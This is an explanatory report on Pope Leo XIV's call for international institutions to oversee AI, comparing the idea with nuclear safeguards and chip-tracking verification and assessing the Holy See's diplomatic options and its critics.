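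1. *Declaration.* A country that has renounced nuclear weapons tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. The operators of its plants keep accounts of every movement, rather as a bank does with money.
2. *Inspection.* Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras, and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. They look above all for missing material in amounts that could make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.
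3. *Finding.* If the figures don't match or a country keeps inspectors out, the agency asks for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, its director general reports to the Board of Governors.
4. *Board.* The governors, who represent 35 countries, can vote that the country has broken its agreement. They can demand that it put things right and cut off technical help, and they report the case to the UN Security Council.
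5. *Security Council.* The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The Board found that Iran had broken its agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. North Korea's case turned out worse. The Board reported the country to the Council in 1993, but it left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job there, but the governments that received their findings couldn't agree on a response that worked.

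Iraq showed a different weakness in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Until the Gulf War of 1991, it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. The agency later wrote a protocol giving inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to accept it.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

An AI agency could count chips, but it couldn't count models the way the IAEA counts plutonium, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Chips are physical objects, frontier AI needs thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and three firms supply the special memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track nearly every new AI chip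 from the factory. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

Inspectors can also visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible with today's technology, but they take a lot of labour and don't show what happens between visits. A chip training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Cameras, power meters and special features on the chip could help tell the difference, though some of these methods are still being developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler checks for chips sold abroad, such as having an auditor direct a live video tour of the building or ask the owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. Governments could try these checks now to enforce export rules and later use them for a treaty.

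The hardest task is finding undeclared chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million may be unaccounted for. In one study, satellite images revealed every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large and unusual cooling equipment, but the method missed the smaller sites.

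A rough calculation shows how much this matters. An H100 running at about half its top speed performs some 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives the following training times for a hidden facility:

| H100s or equivalent | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless disguised | 2 days | 6 years |
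| 1,000 | Cooling looks like a hotel's | 3 weeks | Over 60 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | Over 600 years |

A lower ceiling makes the treaty stricter but harder to verify. If the ceiling were 10²⁴, a cheat could break the treaty in three weeks in a building that satellites would probably miss. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would let inspectors concentrate on very large sites, but developers could legally train far more powerful models. Better algorithms make both problems worse every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little.

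The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on who gets inspected and punished. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, from the full inspections it requires of everyone else. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out most of the companies it was created to watch. Those five countries are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto sanctions against itself. The draft treaty avoids the veto by letting members act without the Council, but if either the United States or China cheated, only the other would be strong enough to do much about it.

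A company is a simpler target because its own government can fine it or cut off its electricity, but that government must be willing to act, and Norland's was not.

### The American and Chinese positions

The US government rejects all of these proposals. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He added that AI is almost completely good but has some bad elements that people must manage very carefully. His administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", which is confusing because the researchers who want a treaty use that term only for AI far beyond human ability.

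Other officials have taken the same position. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He wanted partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. Ahead of the G20 summit in Miami in December, a White House official said that Washington would press the other large economies not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

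Trump has warned that global rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. That is a good argument against rules that only the United States would obey, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries and that each can verify. The difficulty of finding hidden chips is a better reason for American caution. Trump's government objects to giving foreigners a say in controlling AI rather than to control itself, since at home it reportedly requires something close to approval before a developer releases a frontier model. An American official could fairly argue that voters can remove a president who abuses this power but can't remove an international inspector.

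Chinese leader Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control and for countries to cooperate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) had already contrasted Xi with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China isn't opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China officially supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN, two years before proposing its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

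This preference suits China's interests. China has a veto in the UN Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly, while a club of rich democracies could write the rules without it. It would have particular reason to distrust Trager and colleagues' design, because a ban on selling chips to uncertified countries would closely resemble existing US export controls against China. Supporting UN oversight in general is also a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

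The two governments' positions still allow willing middle powers, such as the twenty countries that spoke up in September, to form their own body. It could agree on standards, share inspectors and refuse unsafe imports. It couldn't inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without an invitation, but a developer that wanted to sell in all twenty countries might invite its inspectors.

### Speed, sovereignty and power

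Ho and colleagues worry that an international organisation would be too slow. The atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 came into existence in July 1957, which was quick for diplomacy. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If an AI agency took as long to set up as the atomic agency did, that cost would fall more than sixtyfold in the meantime. One remedy is to put only the aims in the treaty and let technical staff change the numbers. Another is to start with a few countries, though Ho and colleagues note that those left out at the beginning may be harder to bring in later.

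Certification seems to address the fear of losing sovereignty, because each country keeps its own laws and regulators and the international body only checks them. That also fits the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. But it addresses the fear better for some countries than for others. About forty members write the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, and some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them. Ho and colleagues say that many outsiders adopt these rules because they consider them in their own interest. Some surely also fear losing access to foreign banks. A small country that must accept AI rules written elsewhere or lose its export markets has consented with little choice. Kenya therefore has a stronger sovereignty objection than the United States, which would write the rules if it joined.

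Inspectors are a greater risk to a developer's secrets when they come from a rival country. Automatic checks on the chips could reduce the need for inspectors to visit, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them.

An institution with the power to stop dangerous AI projects could abuse that power. The draft superintelligence treaty would track chips, monitor training and have governments question researchers about their work, under a council that begins with two members. Its drafters admit that authoritarian governments could misuse these measures. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This is a serious reply, but it will persuade only readers who think companies could build such a system soon. To other readers, the treaty would bring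 certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

They suggest narrow powers, control by several countries and transparency as safeguards. Even with these, a two-member council would fit badly with Leo's wish for international institutions to respect the diversity of peoples and his complaint that a few people determine the morality of AI.

Finally, countries that stay outside may gain from everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Trade penalties, which are meant to make staying out expensive, would probably be enough for hospital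 software, where the outsider mainly wants customers. But a government that expected frontier AI to bring it military dominance might accept the loss of some exports.

### The Pope and the campaign against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one way to carry out such a ban.

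The institute helped to organise the Pope's meeting a year later, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, praised the Vatican there. Neither this nor an adviser's signature commits Leo to the campaign. His October speech doesn't mention superintelligence, a limit on computing power or a pause in training, and the only ban he urged was on lethal autonomous weapons.

Leo XIV and the campaigners both hold that people can choose the future of AI and may refuse some of it, and both want independent oversight of developers. Leo XIV also told the researchers that those who see AI as merely a race to be won risk looking only at the finishing line and forgetting the people left behind. The campaigners mainly fear what happens to everyone, including the winner, once somebody wins.

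Campaigners can also quote Leo's preference for reliable systems over very powerful, uncontrollable ones, but he didn't make the further argument needed to justify a prohibition.

The two requests would affect different people. Leo's request covers the hospital's ranking system and the patient it harmed. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't help that patient. But a company could meet every shared standard, admit inspectors, compensate anyone it injured and still be trying to build a superintelligence. The campaigners would stop that company, and Leo doesn't say in his paragraph on institutions whether anyone should.

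## What the Holy See can do to bring such institutions about

Only governments can create the international institutions Leo asked for, and the Holy See can't force them to. It has no army, and it is too small a customer to put pressure on AI developers, so it has to rely on persuasion. It does have diplomats in most of the world, and people who rarely talk to each other will often come to Rome when a pope invites them.

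### Seats and votes

The Holy See had diplomatic relations with 184 states and the European Union in January 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026). The serious gap is China, where the Holy See has an agreement with Beijing on appointing bishops but no embassy. The Holy See Mission's *Countries and Multi-lateral Organizations with which the Holy See has Diplomatic Relations* dates relations with China to 1942, but that refers to the government now in Taiwan. An agreement on frontier AI would depend mostly on the United States and China, and papal diplomats can easily reach only the United States.

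The Holy See's rights differ a lot from one organisation to the next:

| Body | Status | What this allows on AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Observer since 1964 | Speaking and circulating papers, but no vote |
| UNESCO | Observer | Speaking, but no vote |
| International Telecommunication Union, which organises AI for Good | Member, through Vatican City State | A vote |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Member since 1957 | A vote among all members, but it has never sat on the Board that judges violations |
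| Council of Europe | Observer | Joining the AI convention, which it helped negotiate |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Party | A full part in decisions, including a veto |

The Holy See can't vote or nominate candidates in the UN General Assembly, and it can co-sponsor a draft resolution only if the draft mentions the Holy See (United Nations, 2004). But it has a full vote at UN conferences open to "all States". If governments called such a conference to write an AI treaty, the Holy See could negotiate and vote on the text, though it probably couldn't sponsor the resolution that called the conference.

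The Holy See had the same veto as Russia in the Geneva weapons talks. It could have blocked the weakened decision in November, but that would have left the experts with no mandate to write anything.

An easier step would be for the Holy See to ratify the Council of Europe's convention, which it had not even signed by the end of 2025. Its ratification would count toward the five needed to bring the convention into force. Ratifying would change little in a state with a few hundred inhabitants, but it would let Leo ask other governments to accept duties he had already accepted. The Holy See has been slow to join a treaty before. Francis published an encyclical on the environment months before governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, but the Holy See joined the agreement only in 2022.

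The Holy See's diplomats use their right to speak at the UN. When the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI briefed governments in June, the Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel's work and warned that norms and institutions were falling behind the technology. It didn't propose giving the panel the power to demand records from developers.

### The Vatican's AI commission

Leo approved the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 3 May 2026, shortly before his encyclical came out. The commission has representatives from the Holy See's departments (dicasteries) for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and from the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. Fortune (2026) reported that the Church had never before formally coordinated its work on AI through a single body.

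The commission's mandate is narrow. Its founding text, Czerny's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), requires the coordinating department to help members work together and share information about their AI projects, including policies on AI use within the Holy See. It does not mention governments or international institutions. The human development department coordinates the commission for the first year, a term the Pope can renew.

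At the commission's first meeting, on 17 June, the members described their existing projects and discussed a website and guidelines, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who has since retired as head of the dicastery but still leads the commission, said in December that they were "just starting", according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). The members meet about once a month and hope to propose guidelines for the Holy See and local churches.

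InfoVaticana also reports that the Secretariat of State attends the commission only as an observer. The Secretariat runs the Holy See's diplomacy and would have to negotiate any treaty. Its observer role makes sense if the commission coordinates internal work, but it also means the commission is unlikely to produce a plan for international institutions.

The guidelines could still matter outside the Vatican. Catholic organisations run more than 5,000 hospitals worldwide, and the guidelines could advise them to buy a system for ranking patients only if an outside body had tested it and patients could challenge the results. Developers would then have a commercial reason to accept two of Leo's requirements before any government acted. The Holy See doesn't own most of these hospitals and couldn't make them all comply, but it has more influence over them than over the US Congress. Czerny hasn't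 announced any such advice.

### What signing the Rome Call requires

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020 and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were missing. Other companies have since joined, including the chip designer Qualcomm and the business software company Salesforce in 2025. The Rome Call has also gained support from other faiths. Representatives of eleven world religions took part in an event in Hiroshima in July 2024 that brought sixteen new signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

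The signatories' obligations are less clear. In Rome Call's 2020 press release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, they "express their desire to work together" to promote six principles. The Holy See Press Office (2024) described a stronger commitment, to follow the principles. Neither version provides for inspections or penalties, or gives a patient anywhere to complain if a signatory's product harms her. The group AI and Faith compared the Call with statements from more than thirty other organisations. It found the Call one of the briefer ones and criticised it for not stating any consequences for signatories that break the principles.

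The group also complained that the Call left out accountability. Fortune listed one of the Call's principles as "responsibility" in 2020. That principle is now listed on the Rome Call website as "accountability", with the explanation that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The new name is closer to Leo's vocabulary, but it doesn't come with a procedure for identifying that person.

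A defender could reply that the Call was a good first step. Through it, a pope's bioethics academy and two large technology companies agreed on a vocabulary before most people had used a chatbot, and religious leaders whom regulators seldom consult joined later. If the principles are now widely known, as Leo believes, the Call deserves a little of the credit. But it also illustrates his complaint, because more than six years of collecting signatures haven't produced any independent oversight.

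### The Castel Gandolfo assembly

From 14 to 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI experts met at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear war. More than 200 people took part, according to Adibuah (2026), *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*. The organisers expected people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to ICN's *World experts to discuss peace and AI at Castel Gandolfo*. If the Tsinghua delegates came, the Vatican brought Chinese academics and American developers to the same event even though it has no embassy in Beijing.

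The meeting ended at Rome's city hall, where participants signed the Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace. IPS (2026) reports that the declaration opposes leaving AI solely to military or commercial interests and calls for international cooperation. Like the Rome Call, it doesn't bind any government. The signatories included former heads of government, who can speak more freely than those in office but can't commit their countries.

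The Vatican was more the host of the assembly than its organiser. Outside groups promoted it, among them the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. During the Cold War, Pugwash meetings helped American and Soviet scientists develop ideas that later contributed to arms control treaties. Private talks about how to verify limits on AI could be similarly useful, and might suit the Vatican better than another public declaration. It already has a confidential channel to the industry in the Minerva Dialogues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026) mentions this series of conversations between Vatican officials and technology leaders.

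### The ban on nuclear weapons

The treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017, is a good test of what the Holy See can add to a campaign. Austria, Mexico and a few other governments led the effort with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The Holy See's main contribution to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was a moral argument. In 1982 John Paul II had accepted nuclear deterrence as a temporary step toward disarmament. At a conference in Vienna in December 2014, the Holy See presented a paper arguing that this acceptance was no longer justified, because the nuclear powers were treating deterrence as permanent. Francis sent a message to the opening of the treaty negotiations in March 2017. The Holy See voted for the treaty in July, then signed and ratified it on 20 September, the first day possible. Only Guyana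 and Thailand also ratified it that day.

The treaty would almost certainly have passed anyway, since 122 states voted for it and only the Netherlands voted against. All nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed out, as did every member of NATO. Poland and Italy have large Catholic majorities, but they sided with NATO over the Pope. Many Latin American countries joined, but they had already banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, long before Francis became pope.

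So the Holy See helped willing governments explain a decision they already favoured, but it didn't persuade the governments that had the weapons. The same might happen with an AI treaty. The twenty countries that called for a global oversight body in September would probably welcome papal support, but most frontier AI comes from other countries.

### Did Francis change minds about the climate?

A pope can also try to influence governments through their voters. The best evidence comes from the United States after June 2015, when Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment.

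*The Francis Effect* (Maibach et al., 2015) compared nationally representative surveys of American adults from spring 2015 and that autumn, after Pope Francis had visited the country. The share worried about global warming rose by 8 percentage points among all Americans and by 11 among Catholics. In the autumn, 17% of Americans and 35% of Catholics said the Pope's position had influenced their own views.

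These figures probably overstate his effect. The surveys had no comparison group of people whom the Pope's message hadn't reached, and other events in those months, including President Obama's new limits on power plants and the preparations for the Paris climate conference, may also have changed people's views. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their minds.

Li and colleagues (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*. They interviewed 1,381 American adults by telephone shortly before the encyclical and 1,374 shortly after it, deliberately including extra Catholics. They found no general rise in concern about climate change, even among Catholics. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who hadn't, but the reverse was true among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the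 Pope as less credible on the climate, so some of them apparently dismissed his judgment on the subject rather than change their politics.

This doesn't prove that the encyclical drove people apart. People who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to hold strong partisan views already. *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt et al., 2017) avoided this problem with an experiment that showed a photograph of Francis to randomly chosen participants in a national survey. Those who saw it were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue, and the effect on feelings of personal responsibility was strongest among Republicans. But showing people a photograph just before a questionnaire is a very limited test, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

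The studies apply only partly to AI. By 2015, Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for decades, so many had a position to defend. Opinions about AI oversight are newer, and some politicians in both parties support it, so a pope may have more room to persuade. That could change if voters come to see oversight as opposition to President Trump. Because Leo is American, his compatriots might listen to him more closely, or they might see him as a participant in their politics.

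None of the three studies measured whether a government changed a law, let alone whether it agreed to an international institution. People can share the Pope's worries about AI and still vote based on food prices. Even a large effect on American Catholics would not change Chinese policy.

### How people responded

Few people outside the meeting responded publicly to the October speech. The Associated Press quoted only the Pope, and Catholic outlets mostly summarised the speech. By early December, no government or leading AI company seems to have responded to his paragraph on institutions. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" three weeks after the speech, but apparently not in reply to Leo. The warmest response came from Gary Marcus, who had been a guest at the meeting.

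The encyclical got much more attention. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation in May. The Pope thanked him in the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) and accepted his invitation "to walk together". But a company gives up little by being friendly to a pope, and critics called Anthropic's own draft bill for American lawmakers weak.

*Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?* (Dobrygowski, 2026) is one of the more hopeful secular responses. Dobrygowski, a lawyer who teaches technology governance, thinks the encyclical could rally people who want AI regulated but have lacked a leader as prominent as their opponents. He believes governments and companies could turn its ideas into regulations, internal rules and international frameworks. He doesn't explain how they would do so despite the governments that object.

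Catholics disagree more about how closely the Church should work with AI than about whether AI needs rules. *Catholic AI* (Shiner, 2026) describes a growing movement of Catholics who build AI products. Czerny told Shiner that demonizing AI would be wrong but that technologies are "never neutral", and he named accountability as one of his great concerns.

### Criticisms of the Vatican's role

The anonymous blog post *On Magnifica Humanitas* criticises the encyclical for identifying problems without proposing solutions. Leo asks for an "ecology of communication", for example, but gives no guidance on regulating the algorithms that spread falsehoods. The post accepts that an encyclical can suitably leave solutions out, and argues that *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour, changed the law through the organisations it inspired. By that standard, it is too early to judge Leo XIV's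 encyclical.

The blogger also accuses Leo of never considering whether people should build certain AI systems at all. This criticism has been harder to defend since October, when he said people must sometimes refuse applications of AI.

The complaint about vagueness is more justified against the Pope than against his diplomats, whose paper for the Geneva weapons talks specified which weapons a treaty should prohibit. The diplomats could write a similar paper on civilian AI, setting out who should inspect developers and where victims could complain. Governments would then have a specific proposal to debate rather than a general appeal.

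The Vatican's choice of partners has also drawn criticism. *On Magnifica Humanitas* objects that Olah's presence could look like an endorsement of one company's idea of responsible AI, and that the panel in May included nobody from civil society. Dobrygowski saw his presence as a hopeful sign that people who build AI could meet people who want to govern it. The October meeting invites the opposite objection, because the Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise it, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Working with both sides makes the Vatican somewhat less likely to become a mouthpiece for either. But people who have been harmed by AI, or who must work with it, have been much less visible at these events than scientists and executives. The next meeting could include nurses and patients from a hospital that uses AI.

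The most uncomfortable criticism concerns the Church's record on child sexual abuse. In February 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accused the Holy See of policies that had let priests keep abusing children unpunished. The Holy See replied that its duties under the children's rights convention applied in Vatican City, not to Catholic institutions in other countries, and that the committee had interfered with Church teaching on matters such as abortion. AI companies could make similar arguments about what their subsidiaries and customers do abroad. Leo said in September 2026 that parts of the Church had sometimes been "abusive" but that he wouldn't call sexual abuse in the Church "systemic", according to CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026). Many survivors would disagree, and they have reason to doubt the Church's call for independent oversight.

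The Pope's call can be right despite the Church's bad record. Arguably, the Church has learned through terrible harm to others what happens when an institution investigates itself. One speaker at the encyclical's presentation said that its principles, including transparent and accountable power, also apply inside the Church, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a transcript on the transcription company Rev's website.

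The Holy See has also accepted outside inspection when it had to. After years of scandals at the Vatican bank, it let Moneyval, the Council of Europe's committee against money laundering, examine its finances. In 2012 the inspectors found that it fully or largely met only nine of the sixteen most important standards, and they criticised its financial supervision. The report was public, and the Holy See changed its laws and let the inspectors return.

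It could do the same with AI. Vatican City State has had guidelines for its own use of AI since January 2025, and a five-member commission monitors them. But one member works for the department that runs the state's computer systems, so this isn't independent oversight in Leo's sense. An outside auditor could examine the Vatican's few AI systems within weeks, and Leo could invite one without any other government's consent.
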